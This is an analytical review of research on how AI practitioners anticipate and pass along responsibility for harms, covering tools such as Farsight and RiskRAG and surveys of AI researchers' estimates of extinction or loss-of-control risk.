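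The dropped deadline hurts the client and makes the product look bad, so all of these considerations lead to the same conclusion. They work poorly for the office that gradually stops reading its own mail, because its staff would look like very loyal users. One IBM developer had postponed work on the risk that an agent would exploit its users' trust, putting it "much longer along the road map, not right now".

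Some developers prioritised risks that they didn't fully know how to reduce. One gave leaks of proprietary data a high rank, partly because nobody yet fully understood how to prevent them. Developers therefore don't ignore a risk just because it is hard to prevent, at least when it threatens the product. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that practitioners set aside takeover stories simply because they can't test them.

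Some people define harm so narrowly that no ordinary software would count as harmful. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an early industry study, found that developers thought of harm mainly as physical injury. Boyarskaya and colleagues found authors who wrote as if harm meant only war, government misuse or mass disaster. Some of these authors assured readers that their work "does not pose foreseeable risks regarding defense, security, and other sensitive fields". Practitioners are more often accused of looking at small harms and ignoring disasters.

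### Deciding who acts

Several parties could prevent the missed deadline. The model's developer could train it to omit less, the summariser's team could show every date in a thread, the company that buys the product could forbid summaries of contract negotiations, and the employee could read the emails. Because any of them could act, each can reasonably hope that another will.

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. The practitioners assigned responsibility to lawmakers, employers, clients and users, and also to the machines, which can change after release in ways nobody planned. They kept a share for themselves because only they understood the technical choices. One said that others tell them "what to do, not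 how to do it". Another relied on the ethical standards of his employer, which he called "a highly, highly ethical company", but he couldn't remember what the letters in its motto stood for.

Widder and Nafus argue that the way people build software encourages this. Modern software is *modular*, meaning that developers assemble it from self-contained parts they can use without knowing how those parts work. This saves a lot of effort, but it also lets developers treat everything outside their own part, including the people the finished product affects, as somebody else's concern.

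The engineers they interviewed worked at different distances from the final user. One who made general tools compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making machines whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels. Another built translation demonstrations out of existing components. He knew translations could be biased but assumed the next engineer would know too, and he placed the "final responsibility" with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients worked much closer to the users, but he was glad that programme managers dealt with them because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment.

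The same thing happens with agents. Fifteen of the 35 developers studied by Lee and colleagues said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside their own role. "I'm the tech guy", said one, who thought the organisation should answer for whatever he couldn't make reproducible. Two others disagreed about the user's responsibility. One said that if the tool works badly, the office worker who uses it is to blame, while the other said nobody should lose a job over an agent's mistake.

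Dividing up the work is sensible, and few companies would want every engineer to negotiate with customers. It fails when people hand over a problem and never check that anyone has taken it on. The translation engineer was counting on the next engineer's general knowledge of bias, rather than telling that person what was wrong with this particular system.

### Three obstacles, and how to tell them apart

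A team may release a product with a preventable harm because it didn't see the harm, because it saw the harm but thought it was someone else's job, or because it wanted to act but lacked the time, authority or reward. The remedy depends on the reason, since a list of example harms will help people who haven't seen a harm but not people who have seen it and have no time to fix it.

| Obstacle | What someone on the summariser's team might say | What would suggest that this is the real obstacle |
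|---|---|---|
| Not seeing the harm | "I never thought of managers using it to monitor people" | People change course soon after somebody points the harm out |
| Thinking it someone else's job | "The model's developer should deal with that" | People name the harm readily and name another party along with it |
| Lacking time, authority or reward | "I raised it, but we had a launch date" | People act once a manager, a client or the law requires it |

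The clearest examples of people not seeing a problem come from Do and colleagues' interviews with academics. Thirteen of the academics said that an unintended consequence had affected a later decision, for example by leading them to adjust a project or drop an idea. One hadn't considered a problem until commenters on Reddit raised it, and she was evidently free to act once she knew, because she changed research topics.

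The engineers in Widder and Nafus's study fit the second row better. They consistently acknowledged harms but nearly always described dealing with them as someone else's job. The translation engineer, for example, already knew that translations can be biased, so a reminder would not help.

It is harder to tell whether practitioners are disowning a problem or lack the authority to address it. One of Orr and Davis's interviewees said that, within the law, "it's up to the client". This could be an excuse or an accurate description of who decides. One man interviewed by Widder and Nafus learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but had no part in it. Another of their interviewees, the engineer who watched the garment workers, had no formal veto either, but she and her colleagues kept putting the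 project off until the client lost interest.

The best evidence that lack of time and reward holds practitioners back comes from comparing earlier and later studies. In the studies from 2019 to 2022 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many developers hadn't recognised issues such as fairness as relevant to their own work. In later studies most had, but complaints about too little time, too few staff and management's other priorities continued. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, the rise in awareness should have removed much of the difficulty. However, "awareness" here means only knowing that fairness or privacy is an issue, and a developer can know that without realising that a summary will expose a colleague's illness.

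Legal requirements seem to make practitioners both more aware of potential harms and more motivated to address them. Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four of the surveys in the review that compared their priorities, which Deng and colleagues attribute to existing privacy regulation. Giving practitioners time and instructions may not be enough without such pressure. The organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed had prepared templates and training, but its data scientists cared more about client deadlines. One said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to.

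Lee and colleagues' interviews give a rough count of the obstacles, though their categories differ slightly. Nine developers mentioned the lack of guidance for identifying risks, and eight said hype made it difficult to tell what agents could do. Fifteen said some risks were not their responsibility. Twenty-two complained about how much engineering work safeguards required, 12 said safeguards made the agent less useful, ten said safeguards competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. Thirteen struggled because there were no mature safeguards for agents yet.

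The study almost certainly underestimates how much developers miss, so ignorance may be a bigger problem, relative to lack of means, than these figures make it look. Interviewees can't report harms they never noticed. These developers had also already worked on reducing risks, and they were given a list of risks beforehand. People may also find it more comfortable to tell an interviewer that they had no time than that they didn't care.

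The obstacles often occur together. In Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies, a lack of knowledge or training and the low priority companies gave this work were each reported by more than 120 studies, so at least 81 reported both. One obstacle can also produce another. The virtual-reality lead had arranged to stay away from customers because dealing with them wasn't his job, so he will probably see fewer of the harms that affect them.

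### "We can't foresee every use"

Practitioners can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that nobody can foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. The model underneath the summariser can also write poems, software and ransom notes. Deng and colleagues report that even deciding what counts as a fair output has become harder with generative AI, because there are so many possible outputs and it is often unclear which groups they affect. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote a dilemma that David Collingridge described decades ago. A technology is easy to change early in its life, when nobody can predict its social consequences, but by the time those consequences are clear, change has become slow and expensive.

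Supply chains make prediction harder still. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that finally uses a system may not know its risks. Suppliers keep information to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Some risks arise only when parts from different suppliers interact. Widder and Nafus accept much of this, and criticise ethics checklists for assuming that every developer can see and control the whole chain.

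The reply is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete list of harms. It is a much weaker excuse for having no list, though practitioners also use it that way. Do and colleagues point out that a consequence can be unintended and still be easy to anticipate. One researcher they interviewed had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The researcher said they hadn't anticipated this, but also said "that is kind of why they were funding us".

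General-purpose tools are often less general than their makers suppose. Boyarskaya and colleagues mention software that developers first built to detect sentiment in product reviews and that others later used to predict suicidal intent. The developers could hardly have guessed that use, but they knew they had designed the software for product reviews and could have warned that it might do badly on anything else.

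Developers can also make a harmful use harder even when they can't prevent it. One team in Widder and Nafus's study provided software that detects whether a picture contains a face, and removed the parts that would have made it too easy to turn into a system for recognising whose face it is. Anyone with enough skill could still build such a system, but casual misuse became harder.

Widder and Nafus found that even the people closest to the user placed responsibility elsewhere. These developers have only one use to consider, which suggests that unlimited uses aren't the real reason developers pass responsibility along. They do acknowledge harms more readily. The virtual-reality lead could name specific dangers, including that someone might rework the product to encourage suicide, and his company vetted its customers. The summariser's team also knows exactly what its product is for, so it can't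 explain a dropped deadline by saying that the product has unlimited uses.

The reply is strongest for harms that come from combining systems. Suppose a supplier's purchasing agent reads the summary instead of the emails, finds no new deadline, and books the slower delivery. The summariser's team tested summaries for human readers, who can open the thread when something looks wrong, while the agent's developers tested it on complete emails. Both teams could have worked carefully and still missed the problem, and the client would be the first person in a position to notice it, when the delivery failed to arrive on Wednesday.

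## Do tools and prompts help practitioners foresee more harms?

Researchers have built several tools on the assumption that practitioners miss harms because nothing brings them to mind, so examples and better questions should help. In the most careful experiment, people who had used such a tool for up to 25 minutes went on to name more harms without it. On average, though, these harms were no more likely or severe than those they had named before. None of the studies reports that a tool prevented harm from a released product.

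### How Farsight works

*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who build AI applications by writing prompts, which are plain-language instructions to a language model. Many of these people are designers, writers or lawyers with no training in AI. Wang and colleagues first interviewed ten prompt writers at Google. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did.

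Farsight runs inside the program where someone writes a prompt. Each time the user runs the prompt, Farsight compares it with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database and shows how many resemble it. The warning becomes more conspicuous as the number of similar reports rises. This is a crude measure of danger, because a harmful application that no journalist has written about would produce little warning.

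Clicking the warning opens a sidebar with headlines about related incidents. The sidebar also lists possible uses of the application, which a language model generates and sorts into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses, each with an example of harm. Another click opens a tree that branches from the application to its uses, then to the people each use affects, and then to the harms they might suffer. For the office email summariser, one branch might start with lawyers using it to choose which emails to read before a trial, continue to the defendant, and end with a summary that omits the one message that would clear him. Users can edit or delete any branch, add their own, or ask the model for more.

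### Before and after

Wang and colleagues tested the tool on 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each participant did three exercises:

1. They spent ten minutes listing, without help, the harms that could come from a feature that shortens and improves emails.
2. They spent up to 25 minutes listing harms from a classifier that detects toxic text, this time with one of three aids.
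3. They spent another ten minutes without help, listing harms from a feature that summarises an article in one sentence.

The researchers randomly assigned 14 people to the full version of Farsight, 14 to a "Lite" version without the tree, and 14 to a written guide. The guide combined Microsoft's instructions for thinking about harm with a published list of 20 types of harm. The third exercise was similar enough to the first for a fair comparison, but different enough that people couldn't repeat their answers.

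People who had used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms in the third exercise than in the first, and those who had used the Lite version 3.00 more. The guide group named 0.14 fewer, perhaps because the guide had tired some of them. The researchers' significance tests compared each group with its own earlier performance, not with the other groups, but the gap between the guide and either version of Farsight is large. Wang and colleagues write that the full version was more effective than Lite on every measure, but they are wrong about this one, where Lite users improved more.

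In the first exercise, most participants began with ways the feature could break, such as a wrong summary or badly stored data. One described this as "a very engineering or a very broad feature perspective". By the third exercise, more of them began by asking who would use the feature and for what. All three aids, including the guide, had this effect, but it was strongest with the full version of Farsight. That version also did the most to make people consider bystanders and harms that lead to further harms.

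Bystanders deserve the extra attention. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most publicly reported generative AI incidents harmed people or groups who weren't using the system.

### More harms, but no worse ones

Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated all 989 harms from the study for likelihood and severity. They didn't know which aid a participant had used. Neither the average likelihood nor the average severity changed significantly in any group.

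The steady averages could be encouraging, since they suggest that people didn't pad their lists with trivial or absurd harms. If someone used to name six harms, two of them severe, and now names nine in the same proportion, the list has gained a severe harm. But the instructions also asked for the most likely and most severe harms, and the tool doesn't seem to have made people better at picking those out. A team with time to fix only two problems gains little from a longer list unless it can tell which two to choose.

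The ratings are too inconsistent to support much more than this. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, three raters scored the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. When raters disagree this much, a real improvement could easily go unnoticed. Averages also hide the worst case, since adding one disaster to a list of ten inconveniences would hardly change the mean.

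A longer list of harms isn't necessarily better foresight, either. Nobody could check whether the harms people listed were the ones that later occurred, because the features existed only for the experiment. Participants also did the final exercise immediately after using the tool, so the study doesn't show whether they kept thinking about uses and people afterward.

### Letting a model write the list

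Farsight builds on *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), an earlier tool that leaves less of the imagining to its user. *AHA!* uses a grid whose rows are the people a system affects and whose columns are the ways it could go wrong. Each cell contains an unfinished story. In one story about a hiring system, for example, the reader is a qualified applicant whom the system has rejected, and has to say how this might harm them. Paid crowd workers and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, complete the stories.

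Buçinca and colleagues tried this on five hypothetical systems for hiring, loans, online content, employees' messages and medical diagnosis. They collected 4,113 answers, and only 7% made no sense or described no harm. For the system that checks employees' messages, the 98 crowd workers collectively found about 14 kinds of harm per affected group, as did GPT-3, and their combined answers covered 19. The researchers conclude that combining the two gives more diverse results, but the combined set also had about twice as many answers, which probably explains some of the gain.

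The grid separates false alarms from misses. The answers more often described lost jobs and opportunities when the system wrongly flagged someone's language as toxic, and harm to how people see a social group when it missed toxic language. The summariser's team could also ask separately what happens when a summary omits a real deadline and when it includes a false one.

Nine responsible AI professionals who reviewed the tool's list of harms found some they thought they would have missed. They disagreed about whether a team should see the list at the start or only after making its own. They also warned that teams could end up with a demanding job of reviewing harms instead of the problem of thinking them up. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test whether anyone became better at anticipating harms.

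*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises the concern that generated lists also reflect biases in the model's training data, which could give every team that uses the same model the same blind spots. The lists can also be vague, so *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) gives the model examples of bad answers, such as "Creates bias in the system," and good ones, such as "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality."

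*RiskRAG* relies more on what people have already written. Given a description of a model, it finds risks in the model cards of similar models and in 649 incidents reported in the news, then uses GPT-4o to turn them into a report with example uses and ways to reduce each risk. Risks rank higher if they apply to more of the example uses or have already caused harm. This ranking makes sense for a speech transcriber known to invent violent remarks, but it pushes risks without precedent down the list, including every predicted catastrophe.

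In RiskRAG's main trial, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose between two similar models, read about a real incident along with a risk report, and then chose again. Everyone did this once with RiskRAG's report and once with the risk sections of the original model cards. After reading RiskRAG's report, developers mentioned more risks and remedies when explaining their choice. Designers mentioned more risks, while the improvement among media professionals was not statistically significant.

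This shows that people can use a better list when they have one in front of them, but Farsight's users did more than that. The effect on decisions is unclear. With RiskRAG's report, 82% of developers changed their choice of model, compared with 76% with the ordinary cards. The researchers had deliberately paired models of similar quality, so switching wasn't a sign of better judgement. Developers and media professionals also became less confident after reading the reports, and the drop was not significantly larger with RiskRAG. Some loss of confidence was probably appropriate, since neither model was clearly the right choice.

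### Asking better questions

A form is cheaper than software and can cover things that no database contains. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) designed a 16-question form with the help of 25 company researchers and 16 experts on impact assessment. Researchers describe the project and its intended uses, then list who might gain or suffer. They consider harm from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and intended use. Finally, they rank the harms and plan what to do about them. If they can't fix something themselves, they explain how they will encourage someone else to do so, which is a useful exercise for engineers who assume that the next team will deal with a problem.

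Fifteen research interns at a large US technology company tried the form for a week and spent an average of 81 minutes on it. Most said it helped them identify people and harms they hadn't considered, and 12 said it had convinced them, or convinced them further, that they should think about negative effects. One intern, who was developing technology for blind people, had assumed it could do no harm, but found unintended consequences while filling in the form and planned to change the design. The form suited theoretical work less well. An intern working on the theory of reinforcement learning finished in 25 minutes with 147 words, and said most of the questions about impact didn't apply.

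These results come from the interns' own ratings, and the trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that the form works better than giving people time to write down possible harms without it. Only seven of the 15 interns agreed that they would use the form again. Many found it too long, and one said they would do it "if properly incentivized".

Forms like this one also rely on everyone meaning roughly the same thing by harm. De Miguel Velazquez (2025) questions this assumption in *Beyond Templates*, after teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation. Some practitioners there worried mainly about AGI and competition with China, while others argued for focusing on more immediate risks such as bias and overreliance. The paper is a proposal for doctoral research and has no findings yet. The planned survey and interviews will examine how personal experience, employers and the media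 shape what practitioners regard as harm. If these influences are strong, a template might only help each group list more of the harms it already cared about.

### What the public names

Another way to find missing harms is to ask people who don't build AI. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States, chosen to give a mix of ages and ethnic groups. Participants read about two fictional technologies, one resembling today's generative AI and the other a system five to ten years away with expert-level knowledge. They thought of uses for both and picked the use that AI would change most drastically. They then described what could happen if someone misused the technology for that purpose, or if it worked badly.

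| Harm | Share naming it as a result of misuse | Share naming it as a result of poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income or other financial trouble | 16.3% | 20.7% |
| Physical injury or death | 12.9% | 23.7% |
| Manipulation of people | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Damage to mental health | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Overreliance on AI | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Loss of trust in institutions | 5.8% | 5.4% |
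| Human extinction | 5.8% | 2.0% |

Several of these harms, including overreliance and financial trouble, hardly appear on model cards. The public also mentioned harms that develop more slowly. Some feared that patients would stop trusting doctors after an AI system made mistakes, and others feared that people would lose the ability to think critically.

The comparison with developers is loose. Mun and colleagues compared the public's answers with experts' lists of harms and didn't survey developers. Model cards describe existing models, most of them quite limited, while the survey asked people to imagine a very capable future system. A developer who answered the same questions might also write about mental health or extinction. The public also overlooked some problems, and rarely mentioned the environmental harm AI causes or the workers who label its training data.

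Naming harms did little to turn people against a technology, and 83% thought developers should go ahead with the use they had chosen. This opinion was only weakly related to how serious they considered the use's harms, and the link was not statistically significant. How harmful they thought it would be *not* to develop it was a much better predictor. Practitioners may make decisions in a similar way. If so, a longer list of harms would change few decisions unless it also changed how much they thought the world needed the product.

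### From a list to a changed product

None of these studies reports a change to a shipped product. The closest they come is two statements of intent: the intern's plan to redesign the technology for blind people, and a Farsight user's comment that they would reconsider whether the feature was worth developing. The researchers didn't follow any team through to release, so a tool could have changed a product later without their knowing.

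Studies of these tools rarely follow a product to see whether the tool prevented harm. De Miguel Velazquez cites a 2024 review by Berman, Goyal and Madaio, who found that researchers often test responsible AI tools for usability but not for whether they achieve their purpose. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), for which teams in a classroom filled in assessments for hypothetical video chatbots, had already noted that there was little evidence about such forms. Following a product for a year is much harder than running a 90-minute session, and if a harm never occurs, it is difficult to prove that the tool prevented it. But researchers could at least record which of the listed harms a team acted on before release.

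Participants noticed that Farsight helped them list harms but gave no advice on preventing them, partly because there was no settled way to prevent many of them. One participant found the experience disappointing and stressful, and said "I feel like I can't do much about it." Another worried that people have a limited "empathy quota" and that the tool might use it up on problems they couldn't solve. Some participants thought of remedies themselves, such as letting people appeal when a toxicity classifier removed their posts. After the study, Wang and colleagues added links to safety resources.

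An assessment can also become a formality. Two of the experts who advised on the template worried that a library of completed forms would encourage people to copy answers, as many developers already do with model cards. Deng and colleagues filled in the template for their own project and concluded that it could give users false confidence or help a company look responsible without changing anything. Earlier research they cite on responsible AI had already observed the second problem.

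These tools do little to help practitioners who have noticed a harm but think it is someone else's job or have no time to fix it, and a form that takes 81 minutes might leave them with even less time. Employers have more influence over these obstacles. One of the experts said that researchers at their organisation wrote drastically better assessments after learning that managers and some senior executives would read them. This is one person's account, and none of the trials tested whether an audience with the power to delay a release would improve the answers more than a better tool would.

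## How many practitioners discount extreme risk?

Asked for their single biggest worry about AI, about 3% of AI researchers name human extinction or something similar. Asked for a probability, between 38% and 51% put the chance of such an outcome at one in ten or higher. These results are compatible because a researcher can consider such an outcome that likely and still worry more about something else. Most AI researchers discount extreme risk in this mild sense. Far fewer seem to rule it out, though estimates of how many vary between surveys. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who publish research, so it may not hold for engineers who build products on other companies' models.

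### One worry, in their own words

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London wanted the views of the whole research field. In June 2024 they emailed 99,516 people, picked at random from the 165,226 who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. That group included social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who use it, as well as people who design new models.

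Of the 4,260 people in the final data, 3,718 answered the question about the one thing that worried them most. The team read every answer and gave each one up to three labels. Malicious use was the most common label (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, or roughly 126 people.

That figure looks less striking next to those for more familiar harms. Only 4.5% of answers concerned bias, 4.0% privacy and 1.3% environmental damage. The answers were spread across about 50 labels, so every worry got a small share, and the privacy figure doesn't mean that 96% of AI researchers dismiss privacy.

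The existential risk label also leaves out some closely related answers. Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers, superintelligent or sentient systems in 2.0%, unspecified dangers in 1.6%, and people losing their agency or sense of meaning in 1.0%. With existential risk, these labels add up to 12.0%. Some answers may be counted twice in that total, since one about a misaligned AI wiping out humanity could have two of the labels. The share of answers with at least one of these labels is therefore between 4.0%, the share of the largest label, and 12.0%. It may well be closer to 12.0%, because the shares of all the labels add up to only about 137%, which means that most answers had just one.

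Not everyone in this 12% fears a takeover. One answer under alignment and control was about making "high-stakes decisions using AI" without knowing whether it is aligned with people's interests, which could describe a hospital today. But other categories may include some extreme fears. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of the labelling by hand and notes that few of the people who worried about misuse gave a specific case. Someone who wrote about bad actors could have been thinking of phishing emails or an engineered virus. A few people were clear about what they meant. One of them, whose answer was labelled malicious use, ruled out any fear of a rogue superintelligence and blamed armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations".

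Karanam answers the question in the paper's title with "Our survey suggests not". This is too strong, because the survey question allowed respondents only one worry and so can't show that they had no others. O'Donovan and colleagues also go a little further than their data when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. In their survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, although respondents decided for themselves what AGI meant.

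Among people who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't think so. The great majority of believers named something else. Only 2% of believers worried about hype, compared with 10% of the others. Believers were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but the published figures don't show whether the believers who worried about existential risk also wanted this.

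Karanam reports that about the same share of researchers in universities and in industry named existential risk. Industry researchers more often named hype (7%, compared with 4% in universities) and jobs (9%, compared with 7%), and they were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI. However, the industry group includes researchers at companies ranging from small start-ups to carmakers, so it is a poor guide to opinion at frontier companies.

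### A probability, on request

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers for probabilities in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey run for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, and 2,778 responded.

Every respondent received a general question about the long-run effects of very advanced AI. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each then received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

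| Outcome | People answering | Share giving it at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 51% |

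The median answer was 5% for every version except the one about control, where it was 10%. This is slightly odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, and chance could explain much of the difference between 47% and 51%. Respondents may also have found a catastrophe easier to believe after reading how it would happen.

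Overall, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues found similar optimism, with 87% of their respondents saying that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

### How one engineer could give both answers

Suppose an engineer on the email summariser's team has published a conference paper about it and receives both surveys. In October 2023 she gives a 25% chance to extremely good outcomes, 40% to good ones, 15% to neutral, 10% to bad and 10% to extremely bad. The following June, she gets another email asking what one thing most worries her. She writes "scammers", because her father has just lost money to a caller with a cloned voice.

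This practitioner thinks scams are certain to continue and that extinction, though far worse, probably won't happen. A journalist could truthfully count her among the optimists, among those who see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and among the 97% whose main worry is something other than existential risk, even though her views haven't changed. The first survey measured the probability she assigns to a catastrophe, and the second measured which risk was foremost in her mind. A colleague might put extinction at 1% and still name it as their main worry because nothing else would kill everyone.

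Her mixture of hope and fear is common. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 41%, expected both high risks and high benefits.

The numbers are also compatible. If 45% of the people in the London survey would have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and everyone who named existential risk came from that group, then about one in 13 of the group named it. With the broader total of 12%, the share would be about one in four. Neither share is implausible when people can choose only one worry.

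So both surveys could be right, and another result suggests that they mostly are. Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion, with 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. When AI Impacts asked about concern instead of probability, its respondents put misinformation ahead of takeover, much as those in London did. The difference in questions therefore probably explains more of the gap between the surveys than the difference in respondents.

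### Who answered, and who stayed away

Most people invited to either survey did not respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025 in reply to critics, compares a response rate of 15% for the AI Impacts survey with 4% for the London survey. This exaggerates the difference, because the 15% includes everyone who answered any question, while the 4% includes only those whose answers were analyzed. The London rate was 7.6% counting everyone who started. Counting only those who finished, the rates were about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for London. AI Impacts' rate was still clearly higher, probably partly because it paid people $50 and sent many reminders, whereas O’Donovan and colleagues offered no payment.

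AI Impacts also complains that the London team chose its own population without being transparent about it, doesn't appear to have measured whether respondents were typical, and excluded about 20% of completed surveys. The first complaint seems unfair now, since the published paper lists the subject categories and dates and describes a random draw. The paper also explains that the team excluded people who hadn't ticked a box to give their consent. The complaint about whether respondents were typical is harder to answer. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical, and can only point out that another team using similar methods got a response rate of 8%.

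Critics of AI Impacts suspect that its survey attracted people who already feared AI. Some of its money came from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation, as she generally does when strangers ask her to do more work, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply.

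AI Impacts has good answers to much of this. Seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Women were less likely to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, which would push the estimates up, but people who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part and gave higher estimates, which would push them down. AI Impacts says that much of the funding went on paying respondents, which was meant to make the sample more representative. That doesn't settle whether funders' interests influenced the choice of questions, but Grace and colleagues have published the full list along with the anonymised data.

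Some people, including Thomas Dietterich, did skip the survey because of their opinions. AI Impacts guesses from a tiny informal poll that they might make up 10% of non-respondents, and considers even this too high. If the guess were right, and all of them would have put the chance of catastrophe below 10%, the range of 38% to 51% would fall to about 35% to 47%. This assumes that the other non-respondents think like the respondents, which nobody can check.

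The best evidence that the sample wasn't full of worriers comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts looked separately at those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, including some who couldn't remember thinking about it at all. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so committed worriers can't have produced that figure. But this also makes the 5% less convincing as a forecast, since many respondents had apparently never considered the question.

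Neither survey provides much evidence about ordinary product teams, because both invited only people who had published papers.

### What the wording does to the answers

Dietterich objects to assuming that machines able to do everything will be built. The general question about long-run outcomes makes this assumption, but the three direct questions about extinction don't, and they produced higher estimates than the general question did. The assumption therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the results, although respondents may still have had it in mind from earlier in the survey.

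Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. Most of the questions did leave this out, but the version that included a cause, people's inability to control AI, got the highest estimates, so more detail wouldn't necessarily have lowered them. He also complained that vague talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems, which is an objection about priorities that would apply however well Grace wrote the questions.

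A more basic objection is that AI researchers have no special ability to predict the future. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating them as if they did, and Dietterich doubts that most respondents analysed the risks carefully. The survey's results also give reason to doubt the forecasts. Respondents collectively gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of outperforming them in every *occupation* only by 2116. Since an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

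Grace and colleagues accept that the forecasts are unreliable. In the AI Impacts reply, Grace argues that they are still useful because people often assume that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the answers show that this is wrong. That seems right, because the survey is much better evidence of what researchers believe than of what will happen, and whether practitioners dismiss catastrophe is a question about their beliefs.

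People who write 5% may not mean 5%, because the format of a question can change their answer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they instead completed the phrase "1 in X", after seeing the odds of rare events such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

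AI Impacts doubts that this happened with AI researchers. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave far more than 5%, and it is hard to believe that 20% or 50% means "practically never". People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates, though they would have had more opportunities to compare extinction with other rare events. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't rule out a milder version of the problem. A person with no real idea might choose 5% or 10% because it sounds like a modest chance. Since 10% is a natural answer, the share of researchers giving *more than* 10% is probably well below the 38% to 51% who gave at least 10%.

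News reports also distorted the result by describing it as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Two of the survey's outcomes, "extremely bad" and "permanent and severe disempowerment", include futures in which people survive. AI Impacts admits that extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, because some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments.

### Denying it, doubting it and ranking it lower

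How many researchers discount extreme risk depends on whether one counts those who think it impossible, improbable or a lower priority. Only a minority seem to think it impossible. On the general question in the 2023 survey, 64% gave a chance above zero to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so at most 36% gave extremely bad outcomes no chance, and some of those may have rounded a tiny number down to zero. In the London survey, 1.4% said that nothing about AI worried them, including one who wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software".

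A 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues cite, found more scepticism. In it, 64% of respondents disagreed that AI systems' decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. However, only 327 of about 6,300 eligible people took part, and a person can give something a 2% chance without calling it plausible. The survey also predates ChatGPT, which made the subject much more prominent.

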